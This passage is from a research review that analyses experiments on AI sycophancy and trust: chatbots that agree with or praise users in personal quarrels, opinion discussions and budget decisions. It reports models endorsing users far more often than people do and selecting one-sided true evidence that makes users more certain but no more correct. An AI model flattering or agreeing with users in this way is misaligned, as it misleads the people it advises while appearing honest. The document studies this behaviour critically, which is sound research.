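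People who were also complimented were more suspicious. Of the roughly 56 who talked to the chatbot that both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism. One called it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a yes-man, whom people tend not to take seriously. A 34-year-old woman complained that it "agreed with everything I said but didn't really add much information". Her complaint was about competence rather than honesty, and it suggests that undue agreement can make an assistant seem less useful even to someone who doesn't question its motives.

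However, a 69-year-old man who had talked to the same chatbot found it warm and personable, and said that its points "pleasantly countered" his own. Either the chatbot had failed to follow its instructions, or he took its opening remarks about both sides as a sign of independence. Sun and Wang caution that the comments illustrate themes and do not establish differences between the four groups.

In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun argues that people often recognise excessive flattery, but that agreement in a neutral tone is much harder to detect. Compliments may activate people's persuasion knowledge and make them see the agreement as a tactic too. If so, removing the praise from a sycophantic assistant could make its agreement more persuasive.

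The experiment doesn't test this explanation well. If a neutral tone hid the chatbot's shifts of opinion, people should have noticed fewer shifts in the neutral, agreeing chatbot than in the praising one. Sun and Wang asked participants about this, but report the answers only averaged over both tones. The man of 26 had noticed the agreement but had a flattering explanation for it.

### Effects on people's opinions

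Sun and Wang also asked participants for their opinion of driverless cars before and after the conversation. Neither praise nor agreement significantly affected the average change in opinion, but the average could easily hide an effect, because an agreeing chatbot encourages enthusiasts to be more enthusiastic and sceptics more sceptical, and these changes cancel out.

Sun and Wang therefore counted how often a participant's existing opinion was reinforced. The rate was 72.9 per cent for the neutral, agreeing chatbot, 67.9 per cent for the praising, agreeing one, 60.4 per cent for the praising, balanced one and 57.1 per cent for the neutral, balanced one. This ranking fits the idea that people are most receptive to agreement without compliments. However, "reinforced" includes opinions that did not change, so a participant who ignored the chatbot would count. The 15.8-point gap between the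 highest and lowest rates is also within the margin of error, which is about 18 points if about 50 people in each group had an opinion to reinforce.

Naveed and Fain counted only opinions that moved further from neutral. This happened in 28.3 per cent of discussions with the ordinary chatbot and 19.0 per cent of those with the accuracy-first version. The two versions instructed to be sycophantic had rates close to the ordinary one's. People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6 per cent of those with the ordinary one.

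A larger set of experiments suggests that the content of an agreeing reply changes people's opinions more than its manner does. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues had 3,285 people talk to chatbots, mostly about political topics such as gun control. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in the last of the three experiments, some agreeing chatbots supplied facts while others only validated what the person had said. Attitudes became more extreme and more certain mainly because of one-sided facts, whereas validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

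Praise made little difference to how often Sun and Wang's agreeing chatbots reinforced opinions, probably because both supplied one-sided facts. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. Since lack of bias is part of integrity, agreement may make an assistant seem more honest even as its answers become less balanced.

None of this measures reliance. Sun and Wang's participants had no decision to make about driverless cars, and the closest measure was whether they intended to keep using the chatbot and recommend it to others. People might answer that mainly based on how much they enjoyed the conversation. If Rathje and colleagues' distinction also applies to advice, compliments would have more effect on whether the organiser returns to the assistant than on how many lunches she orders.

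## Agreement with users in personal conflicts

People care more about whether they were wrong to upset a sister-in-law than about whether a chatbot shares their view of driverless cars, and a chatbot's opinion on the dispute could affect whether they apologise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side in such a dispute. Its lead author, Myra Cheng, also led the survey of metaphors for AI. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers only two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, but gives more detail on the methods.

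People rated the agreeing chatbot higher, not lower, on a measure of integrity. This main result counts against extending the ingratiation hypothesis from praise to agreement.

### Written disputes and real ones

Two of the experiments used disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose four posts in which the top comment blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. In one, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. In another, a mother berated her sister for asking the mother's 16-year-old daughter to cook dinner.

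Participants imagined that they had written the post, then read one reply to it. The agreeing reply was GPT-4o's original answer. The disagreeing reply was GPT-4o's rewrite of that answer to follow the arguments of a Reddit comment that blamed the poster. One experiment, with 804 people, also varied the reply's tone. The other, with 801, varied whether participants believed an AI or a person had written it.

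In the live-chat experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own, such as one about leaving somebody out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers looked for disputes in which either side might have a point. They told one version of GPT-4o to see the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had the same instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, so they differed mainly in whether they agreed with the user.

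The table shows how many points higher or lower people's ratings were, on seven-point scales, after the agreeing chatbot than after the disagreeing one. The first column averages over both tones in the experiment that varied tone.

| Rating | Written dispute | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
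| Quality of the response | +0.42 (9%) | +0.46 (9%) |
| Performance trust | +0.27 (6%) | +0.43 (8%) |
| Moral trust | +0.29 (6%) | +0.45 (9%) |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +0.54 (13%) | +0.61 (13%) |

The gains in trust were modest. Judging from the published margins of error, moral trust in the live chat had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so agreement raised it by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on how right people felt was more than twice as large.

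The letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute are the closest thing to a measure of reliance. Half of the participants the assistant had agreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those it had disagreed with. The letters therefore tended to follow the assistant's verdict, though writing a letter for researchers is easier than making a real apology.

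These results don't show how much the agreeing chatbot changed people's minds by itself, because participants rated how right they were only after the reply, and every reply took a side. The gap could have arisen because agreement made people surer of themselves, because disagreement made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as agreement.

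The same gap affects the results on trust. The disagreeing chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to condemn the user regardless of the facts, so some people had good reason to think it unfair. The agreeing chatbot may have gained little trust and only avoided losing any.

### What the moral-trust score contains

Both trust scores come from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. Performance trust is the average of four items: dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust is the average of six:

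- is moral
- is truthful
- is considerate
- has integrity
- is genuine
- has goodwill

"Truthful", "has integrity" and "genuine" describe perceived integrity, and "moral" mostly does too. "Considerate" and "has goodwill" describe perceived benevolence. A chatbot that takes someone's side in a quarrel will seem considerate to that person, whether or not it seems honest.

Those two items could account for the whole result. If agreement raised each of them by 1.35 points and left the other four unchanged, the score would rise by exactly what Cheng and colleagues found in the live chat:

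$$\frac{2\times1.35+4\times0}{6}=0.45$$

Perceived honesty could even have fallen slightly if the two benevolence items rose by more than it fell. The halo effect makes it seem unlikely that only those two items changed. But the paper reports only the combined score, not the separate item scores needed to tell whether perceived honesty changed.

Participants' comments suggest that they didn't find the agreeing chatbot dishonest. They called it "objective" and "fair" and credited it with an "honest assessment". In the preprint's two experiments, 7 per cent of the people the AI agreed with described it as objective or unbiased in their written reflections, compared with 8 per cent of those it disagreed with, a difference that was not significant. This is a crude measure, because most people in both groups didn't mention objectivity. According to Fortune (2026), participants also rated the two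 kinds of reply about equally objective when the researchers asked them directly.

### A friendly tone on top of agreement

The experiment that varied tone comes closer to the question of ingratiation. The neutral replies were impersonal, while the friendly ones sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there". The preprint gives the results as regression coefficients, which show how far each rating rose or fell relative to a disagreeing reply in a neutral tone. For moral trust, agreement alone added 0.61 points and friendliness alone added 0.41. The interaction between them was −0.63, so a reply that was both friendly and agreeing gained

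$$0.61+0.41-0.63=0.39$$

This is less than agreement achieved without the friendliness. The same sum for the other ratings gives the rest of the table.

| Rating | Agreement alone | Friendliness alone | Both | Effect of adding friendliness to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.41 | +0.39 | −0.22 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.16 | +0.25 | −0.22 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.23 | +0.49 | −0.34 |
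| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +0.15 | +2.15 | +0.08 |

At first sight, the results in the right-hand column seem to fit the ingratiation hypothesis. A friendly tone made the agreeing chatbot seem less moral, but its verdict remained just as persuasive. Similarly, Sun and Wang found that praise was associated with lower perceived authenticity only when the chatbot agreed.

However, Cheng and colleagues tested only the interaction, not the drop of 0.22 itself. The interaction shows only that friendliness did less for the agreeing reply than for the disagreeing one. The margin of error on the drop is probably about 0.38, so the drop could easily be due to chance. It shrinks to about 0.1 in the preprint's analysis that adjusts for participants' personalities, demographics and attitudes to AI. The *Science* article gives the interaction as −0.57, but the preprint gives the same figure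 and margin of error for willingness to return, so one of the two is probably wrong. If the interaction is −0.57, the drop would be 0.16.

Performance trust also fell by 0.22, which doesn't fit the premise that an ingratiating manner has no effect on perceived competence. If the drop is real, people seem to have rated the chatbot lower in general rather than specifically for dishonesty.

The wording of the replies suggests another explanation. The neutral disagreeing reply about the pregnancy called the man's actions "poorly thought out" and hinted that such insensitivity was why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The friendly version left out the insult and opened by stressing the importance of being honest, "as a friend would". That would explain why people thought the friendly version was more considerate and genuine. Agreeing replies weren't harsh to begin with, so a friendly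 tone could improve them less.

Both the friendly and the neutral agreeing replies praised the man. Even the neutral one told him that he had been "thoughtful". In the disputes that people read about, some of the trust that agreement gained may therefore have come from praise.

### Less trust in an AI, but no less influence

The experiment that varied the supposed author is better evidence that perceived integrity and influence can vary separately. An AI wrote all the replies, and each was identical under both labels. People gave a reply 1.09 points more moral trust and 0.56 points more performance trust when they thought a person had written it than when they thought an AI had. Agreement added 0.68 points to moral trust, less than the human label did.

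Yet the label had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. They thought the AI was less honest than a person, and somewhat less able, but its verdict affected them about as much. Agreement shifted how right people felt by about 1.5 points, and the margin of error on any difference between the AI and the person was probably nearly half a point. The experiment could therefore have missed a somewhat weaker influence from the AI.

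Another result from the same experiment suggests that influence does depend on integrity, since objectivity is close to integrity. The verdict's effect on how right people felt was 0.72 points larger for each extra point of objectivity they saw in the adviser. But participants rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its verdict, and people who find a reply convincing will tend to think it objective. The label is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned it at random, though it changed who people thought was speaking and not how the reply sounded.

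Recognising sycophancy may not protect people from it either. Dan Jurafsky, one of the paper's authors, told Stanford that people "are not aware" that it makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". In the live experiment, the researchers measured trust before telling participants that the chatbot's stance had been assigned in advance, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the agreeing chatbot less once they knew.

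### Why agreement doesn't look dishonest

A person who believes they were right expects an honest adviser to agree with them. For illustration, suppose a man is 90 per cent sure he was right in a quarrel. He expects a fair-minded adviser to side with him 90 per cent of the time, and one with poor judgement to do so half the time. If he initially thinks both kinds are equally likely, agreement raises the probability that the adviser is fair-minded from 50 to 64 per cent, and disagreement lowers it to 17 per cent. On this account, disagreement hurts an adviser's reputation for both honesty and ability much more than agreement helps it.

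The man hasn't considered that the adviser might be a flatterer, who would side with him every time. If he thought all three kinds of adviser equally likely at the start, agreement would raise the probability that the adviser is fair-minded only from 33 to 38 per cent, and the probability that the adviser is a flatterer from 33 to 42 per cent. People take agreement as a sign of honesty mainly when they aren't thinking about flattery.

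Rathje and colleagues' experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* fit this account. The researchers instructed both the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbots to take a side, but people saw only the disagreeing ones as biased. The first experiment assigned 1,083 people to four groups. Three discussed gun control, one with an ordinary chatbot, one with a chatbot told to validate their views and one with a chatbot told to question them. The fourth talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183, used models from three companies.

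These experiments have an advantage over Cheng and colleagues' because participants gave their opinions both before and after the conversation, as Hedrih explains. Agreeing chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeing ones made them less so, so both kinds probably contributed to the gap Cheng and colleagues found. People also chose to talk to agreeing chatbots when they could, which is firmer evidence of preference than a stated intention to return. They came away with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy, which may have made a chatbot that agreed with them seem more perceptive.

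Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens to the beliefs of someone who never suspects the chatbot. Their model needs no vanity or wishful thinking. The user has seen some initial evidence, $d_0$, and tells the chatbot a hypothesis, $h^*$, that seems plausible in the light of it. The chatbot responds with a new piece of evidence, $d_1$, and the user updates by Bayes' theorem:

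$$p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\propto p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)$$

If a chatbot draws its evidence from the world regardless of what the user said, repeated updating leads the user towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws evidence that would be likely if the user's suggested hypothesis, $h^*$, were true. The user treats this evidence as independent, although it partly reflects their own suggestion.

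Batista and Griffiths proved that such evidence gets people nowhere on average. Once they average over the hypotheses that users might propose and the evidence that the chatbot would give in response, the expected belief after the exchange equals the belief before it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

Suppose the initial evidence leads 70 people out of 100 to propose one explanation and 30 to propose another. The chatbot then gives each person examples that fit the explanation they proposed. The group is still divided about 70 to 30, so it is no nearer the truth, but each person becomes more certain as the examples accumulate.

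To test the model, the researchers had 557 people play a version of a classic guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people who play this game first think of a narrower one, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

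| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants who were given random sequences learned the most and became the least confident. Those who used the ordinary chatbot learned the least and became slightly surer of guesses that were nearly always wrong. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but gave it no instructions about sequences. In this group, 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule, which was not significantly different from the figure for the ordinary chatbot.

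Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. Whether the sequences fitted or contradicted people's guesses made a clear difference to their confidence, but no significant difference to whether they found the rule. Batista and Griffiths concluded that the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm guesses, but their test treated discovery rates up to 11.9 percentage points apart as equivalent, which is very lenient when both rates are below 10 per cent. Also, 16 per cent of the people who got random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

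The sequences designed to confirm people's guesses also obeyed the real rule, so the chatbot misled people through its choice of true examples, and anyone judging its honesty had no falsehood to catch. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the agreeing chatbot invited the user to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its messages, while the disagreeing one did so much more often. A person who has just heard several reasonable points in their favour can't easily tell that the chatbot has left out the points against them.

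Batista and Griffiths' model assumes that the user trusts the chatbot's evidence, so it explains what happens when people aren't suspicious but not why they aren't. They also didn't ask participants how honest the chatbot seemed. Their participants played a number game, which gave them little to feel defensive about, whereas someone who has hurt a relative may want to hear that it wasn't their fault. Wishful thinking probably adds to the effect in real quarrels, even though the model doesn't require it.

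### The comparison with people on Reddit

Besides the experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done. Their headline figure, that the models did so 49 per cent more often than people, seems to be a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action in about 87 per cent of the replies that took a clear position, more than twice the 39 per cent for people.

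Most replies took no clear position, and the researchers left those out. With them included, the preprint's figures show that the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25 per cent of replies, compared with 12 per cent for people. The models explicitly disapproved in 3 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for people. The models therefore differed from people more in how often they disapproved than in how often they endorsed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

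The main objection to this comparison is that the people were mostly strangers on Reddit, who wrote 2,988 of the 3,027 human answers to general requests for advice. Professional advice columnists wrote the other 39. For most of the Reddit questions, the researchers used the comment with the most votes, and readers may vote for bluntness. One commenter told a person asking for advice, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded," which few people would say to a friend.

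Shaoshuai Meng, of Peking University, argued in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that highly rated comments may not reflect behavior in real relationships, where people are also likely to be sycophantic (recounted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that no single comparison can be right, because people use AI both as a neutral outside opinion and as an assistant. They had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute and got similar results with paid online workers. They left open whether friends and relatives would have agreed with the user more or less often.

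The objection matters most for the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people. If friends side with one another as readily as chatbots side with users, the models are more agreeable than strangers but perhaps not more than the people users would otherwise have asked. The objection is even stronger for the second set of posts, all from r/AmITheAsshole. The researchers picked only posts in which the top comment blamed the user, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design, while the models endorsed the user in 51 per cent of cases.

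The experiments with written disputes also depend partly on Reddit, because its users supplied the verdict that the poster was in the wrong. Participants did not know this verdict, and some may have believed that the mother was right to defend her daughter. They would have considered the agreeing reply correct and had no reason to rate it lower. The differences in trust between the two replies are still real, since the researchers assigned the replies at random, but it is less certain that the agreement was unwarranted.

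The objection hardly applies to the live chats. Those participants brought their own quarrels, which nobody on Reddit had judged, and the comparison was between two chatbots. The agreeing chatbot still gained moral trust. The researchers heard only one side of each quarrel, so it remains uncertain who was in the right.

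## Decisions with no correct answer

No one can look up the right amount to give to charity, or the right amount for a city to set aside for the risks of a building project. An experiment on such a decision can show whether an assistant's ingratiating manner changes what people decide, but it can't detect over-reliance, because nobody can show that the assistant was wrong.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) came closest to testing the ingratiation hypothesis directly. They varied praise, asked people how honest the assistant seemed, and recorded the same decision before and after the conversation.

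### Praise in an argument about flood barriers

The 407 participants, all in the United Kingdom, read about an invented city called Harborview that planned to install sensor-controlled flood barriers. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then asked an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 some questions, and afterwards made the decision and rated their confidence again.

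The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone and had no information about the participant's decision. It never recommended rejecting the budget outright, but ended each answer by encouraging the participant to reconsider it.

Half the participants received plain answers, and the other half received answers that opened by praising their question (e.g. "Great question") and contained emojis. Yazan and colleagues call this style warmth, but it is also mildly ingratiating. They separately varied whether the assistant built its explanations around the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

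Participants also rated three statements: that the assistant provided unbiased information, that it was honest, and that it was "of integrity". Yazan and colleagues call the average rating "competent trust", but this name is misleading because none of the statements is about skill. The scale measures perceived integrity, and the experiment did not measure perceived competence.

| Assistant's style | Perceived integrity (1 to 7) | Fall in confidence in the experts (points out of 100) | Approvers who switched to rejecting |
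|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.09 | 11.5 | 60.3% |
| Praise and emojis | 4.87 | 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Personalised | 4.80 | 4.4 | 54.2% |
| Praise, emojis and personalised | 4.79 | 8.2 | 56.4% |

Neither perceived integrity nor the final decision differed significantly between the four groups. Averaged over personalised and ordinary explanations, praise lowered perceived integrity by an estimated 0.07 points, with a margin of error of about 0.26, so the true drop could be as large as a third of a point, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Stock compliments and emojis therefore do far less damage, if any, than the labels Smith and colleagues used to reveal a chatbot's hidden aims.

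People also rated the assistant fairly high on honesty, with an overall average of 4.89 (close to "somewhat agree"), although it had argued only one side. As in the personal quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, people did not seem to rate an assistant lower for being one-sided when nothing drew their attention to it.

More than half of those who first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whatever its style. The experiment doesn't establish Yazan and colleagues' conclusion that people are more likely to defer to an AI than to an expert, because the assistant spoke last and nobody heard the same arguments from a human critic. There was also no group that decided twice without talking to the assistant. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, but probably not many, since only 9.5 per cent of those who first rejected the budget later approved it.

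### What the null result leaves open

For the assistant that did not personalise its explanations, the estimated effect of praise on decisions was small and not significant (standardised β = −0.042, 95 per cent interval −0.201 to 0.117, p = 0.607).

These limits are easier to judge as percentages. The researchers used a probit model, which converts a score into a probability with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ. Their model predicts that 59 per cent of initial approvers would reject the budget after talking to the plain assistant, which corresponds to a score of about 0.23. In the model's original units, the interval for praise runs from about −0.46 to 0.27, so the share who switch after praise could be anywhere between

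$$\Phi(0.23-0.46)\approx 41\%\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi(0.23+0.27)\approx 69\%$$

Praise could therefore have reduced switching by 18 percentage points or increased it by 10, and the experiment could easily have missed either effect.

Combining the personalised and ordinary versions gives a more precise comparison. Among initial approvers, 86 of the 151 who received praise switched (57.0 per cent), as did 80 of the 140 who received none (57.1 per cent). The rates are almost identical, but the margin of error on the difference is still about 11 percentage points.

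Supporting the ingratiation hypothesis would take a much smaller margin. Suppose researchers decided beforehand that a drop of 5 points would matter. To get a margin of error that small, each group would need about

$$n\approx 2\times0.57\times0.43\times\left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 750$$

people who had first approved the budget. At Harborview's approval rate, that means recruiting about 2,100 participants, five times as many as Yazan and colleagues had.

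The praise was also too mild, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. People were roughly 7 percentage points more likely to end up rejecting the budget for each extra point they gave the assistant on the integrity scale. Even if that link is entirely causal, and praise lowered perceived integrity by a third of a point, the most the margin of error allows, switching would have fallen by only about 2 percentage points. The decisions would therefore have looked much the same whether people ignored the assistant's integrity or took it fully into account. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need flattery strong enough to clearly lower perceived integrity.

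### Perceived honesty and the decision to switch

Perceived integrity was significantly associated with switching (β = 0.209, p = 0.040), which is some evidence against the premise that reliance follows perceived competence. But participants rated the assistant after making their final decision, as Genç and colleagues' donors did, so the decision may have influenced the rating. People may also have thought the assistant both honest and capable, and followed it because it seemed capable. The experiment didn't measure perceived competence, so it can't separate these explanations.

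Yazan and colleagues also measured what they call emotional trust, meaning how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant. It did not significantly predict the decision, but it did predict the change in people's confidence in the experts. Unexpectedly, people who felt more comfortable relying on the assistant moved less towards its position, while those who rated its integrity higher moved more.

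Yazan and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to defer to an adviser that seems warm but incompetent. Their result may be a statistical artefact, because the two kinds of trust were correlated at about 0.77. When two predictors overlap that much, a model has little information to separate their effects and can easily give them opposite signs.

The clearest case of perceived integrity and reliance moving in opposite directions involved familiarity with AI terms, not praise. Participants rated how well they knew seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token". Those who knew the terms better rated the assistant lower on integrity, yet they were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it (β = 0.176, p = 0.008). They may have found its arguments good regardless of what they thought of the assistant, or been overconfident in their ability to judge its advice. People evidently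 can act on an assistant's advice even when they have a low opinion of its honesty.

### Praise combined with a personal touch

Praise affected people's confidence in the experts more clearly than it affected their decisions. That confidence fell by an average of 11.5 points after they talked to the plain assistant, but by 4.0 points after they talked to the one that praised their questions. Adding praise therefore made the assistant less persuasive (β = −0.150, p = 0.031).

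This was true only when the assistant gave ordinary explanations. When it personalised them, praise was associated with a further, non-significant fall in confidence of 4 points. Similarly, personalised explanations weakened the plain assistant's influence but not the flattering one's. Praise reduced persuasion by only 1.9 points when averaged over both kinds of explanation (p = 0.43).

Several of the explanations that Yazan and colleagues consider can't account for this crossover:

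- Praise and personal references may reveal an intention to persuade, but an assistant that used both should then have been the least persuasive.
- Emojis may make an assistant seem less competent, but the assistant that used them in personalised explanations did almost as well as the plain one.
- Personalised answers were about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments, but they were longer by the same amount with and without praise.

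A better explanation is that personal references suit a friendly assistant and seem out of place in a detached one. They did make the plain assistant seem warmer, raising its rating from 4.24 to 4.73 out of 7. But this explanation doesn't account for why praise weakened the assistant that gave ordinary explanations. Perhaps "Great question" sounds insincere when the rest of the answer shows no interest in the user. Yazan and colleagues did not ask participants whether the answers seemed natural or manipulative, so neither idea has been tested.

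The crossover may not replicate. The interaction was significant (p = 0.014 in the comparison of group averages), but it accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, and its margin of error was nearly as large as the effect. The interaction that Sun and Wang found between praise and agreement was about as weak. Both results should be replicated before anyone designs an assistant based on them.

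Praise changed people's confidence in the experts without changing their decisions. A shift of a few points in confidence will change a yes-or-no decision only for people who were close to undecided. Average confidence in the experts was also still 60 out of 100 after the conversation, down from 67. The approval question asked about accepting the budget "as is", so a person could reject it while still thinking that the experts were broadly right.

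### Supportive advice at higher stakes

The people in Harborview were fictional, and participants lost nothing by making a poor decision. Under Mayer and colleagues' threshold account, a small loss of trust might matter only when the stakes are higher. In a University of Washington thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su varied both an assistant's style and the risk.

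The 227 participants, all living in the United States, read a conversation between an assistant and a woman called Anna, who was worried about either a security alert on her Google account or a respiratory disease. In the high-risk version of the security story, for instance, criminals had already exposed Anna's password, while in the low-risk version Google was only encouraging her to take precautions. The precise assistant gave her a short numbered list of steps. The supportive one sympathised with her, asked what worried her most, gave similar steps and offered further help. Participants then said how likely they would be to follow the advice in Anna's place.

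Su measured two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust covered professionalism, competence, consistency and general trustworthiness, so it was mostly about competence. Affective trust covered whether the assistant seemed caring and easy to confide in. Neither measure covered integrity separately.

The supportive style raised affective trust by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.044). It seemed to lower cognitive trust by 0.26 points, but this result was not quite significant (p = 0.079). People's intention to follow the advice depended mainly on cognitive trust: each extra point went with an increase of 0.63, compared with 0.08 for a point of affective trust. Together these figures imply a slight drop in the intention to follow a supportive assistant:

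$$0.36\times0.08-0.26\times0.63\approx-0.13$$

This pattern fits the premise that people rely more on assistants they see as more competent, but not the premise that an ingratiating manner doesn't affect how competent an assistant seems. However, sympathy is different from praise, and the supportive replies were also much longer. An assistant that asks several questions before giving any advice may seem less competent because it is slow to get to the point.

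The supportive style reduced cognitive trust, which lowered the intention to follow the advice by an estimated 0.22 points in the low-risk stories and 0.04 points in the high-risk ones. If the threshold account were right and a loss of trust mattered only when the stakes are high, the larger drop should have been in the high-risk stories. The difference between the two effects was far from significant, so the result doesn't support the threshold account, but it isn't good evidence against it either.

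Caring assistants had an advantage in the low-risk stories, where each additional point of affective trust was associated with a 0.29-point increase in intention to follow the advice. This link disappeared in the high-risk stories, but cognitive trust predicted intention in both. Something other than risk may explain the difference, because the high-risk stories also made Anna, the character in the stories, about 40 or 50 years older. Participants were onlookers imagining themselves as Anna, which may also have affected the results.

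Oleksa (2026) measured advice-taking more directly in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. The 108 participants judged each of four moral dilemmas, read an AI's advice, and could then revise their judgement. They could also discuss the advice with a chatbot, which was neutral, expressed care for the user, or spoke as if it and the user faced the problem together.

The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the three groups. But participants rated the chatbots almost the same, so the result mainly shows that people don't respond to a difference in manner they don't notice. People who were unsure of their first judgement did follow the caring chatbot's advice significantly more than the neutral one's. Oleksa found this in an exploratory analysis, where a chance result is more likely, though Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which warmth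 made uncertain people more willing to accept an AI's answers.

### Dividing a lottery prize

In an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants had a chance of winning £97 in a lottery and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without advice. About 150 of the 572 people in the final sample served as the human advisers.

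| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy (d = 0.92), rational (d = 0.98) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers. They also rated it more sycophantic (d = 0.63), and an analysis of the conversations supported this rating. The AI affirmed what the participant planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. The AI and the human advisers each openly challenged the participant in no more than 3 per cent of conversations.

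Maier and colleagues' study is a useful addition to Cheng and colleagues' work, which critics faulted for comparing AI with blunt comments on Reddit. Maier and colleagues compared AI with human advisers who were also strangers, but who chatted privately with one person and had no audience to impress. The AI was still nearly twice as likely as these advisers to affirm the participant's plan.

"Sycophantic" here means agreeing with participants rather than complimenting them, since the questionnaire asked whether the adviser had reassured or contradicted them. Participants who rated their adviser more sycophantic tended to rate it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. Not manipulating people is part of integrity, so the result fits other evidence that agreement doesn't look dishonest. But this is only a correlation, and an adviser who pushes for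 a different donation will seem both less agreeable and more manipulative, even if the advice is sincere.

The large difference in trust did not lead to a detectable difference in donations. Maier and colleagues found a simpler explanation than trust having little effect on behaviour, which is that the AI and human advisers gave similar advice. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' £35.90. People who trust one adviser much more than another will still make the same decision if both give the same advice.

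The AI's suggestions seem to have depended on who it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model directly what to donate, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it ended up suggesting about what an ordinary participant would, apparently by accommodating the user. An adviser can look uninfluential if sycophancy moves its suggestions closer to what people already had in mind.

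Most participants also had little room to be influenced. Those with an adviser stated a provisional donation before the conversation, and this amount explained more than two thirds of the variation in their final donations that remained after accounting for the type of adviser. People who decided alone also differed from the other two groups in not stating a provisional amount.

The figures also don't prove that advice had no effect. People who consulted the AI gave £4.60 less on average than people who consulted nobody, with a margin of error of about £5.70, so the true effect could be a drop of £10, or about a third of the average donation without advice. Maier and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The donations were only 2.4 times as likely if the AI made no difference as if it did, which is weak evidence that it made none.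 The evidence that AI and human advice had the same effect was somewhat stronger, with a Bayes factor of 5.2.

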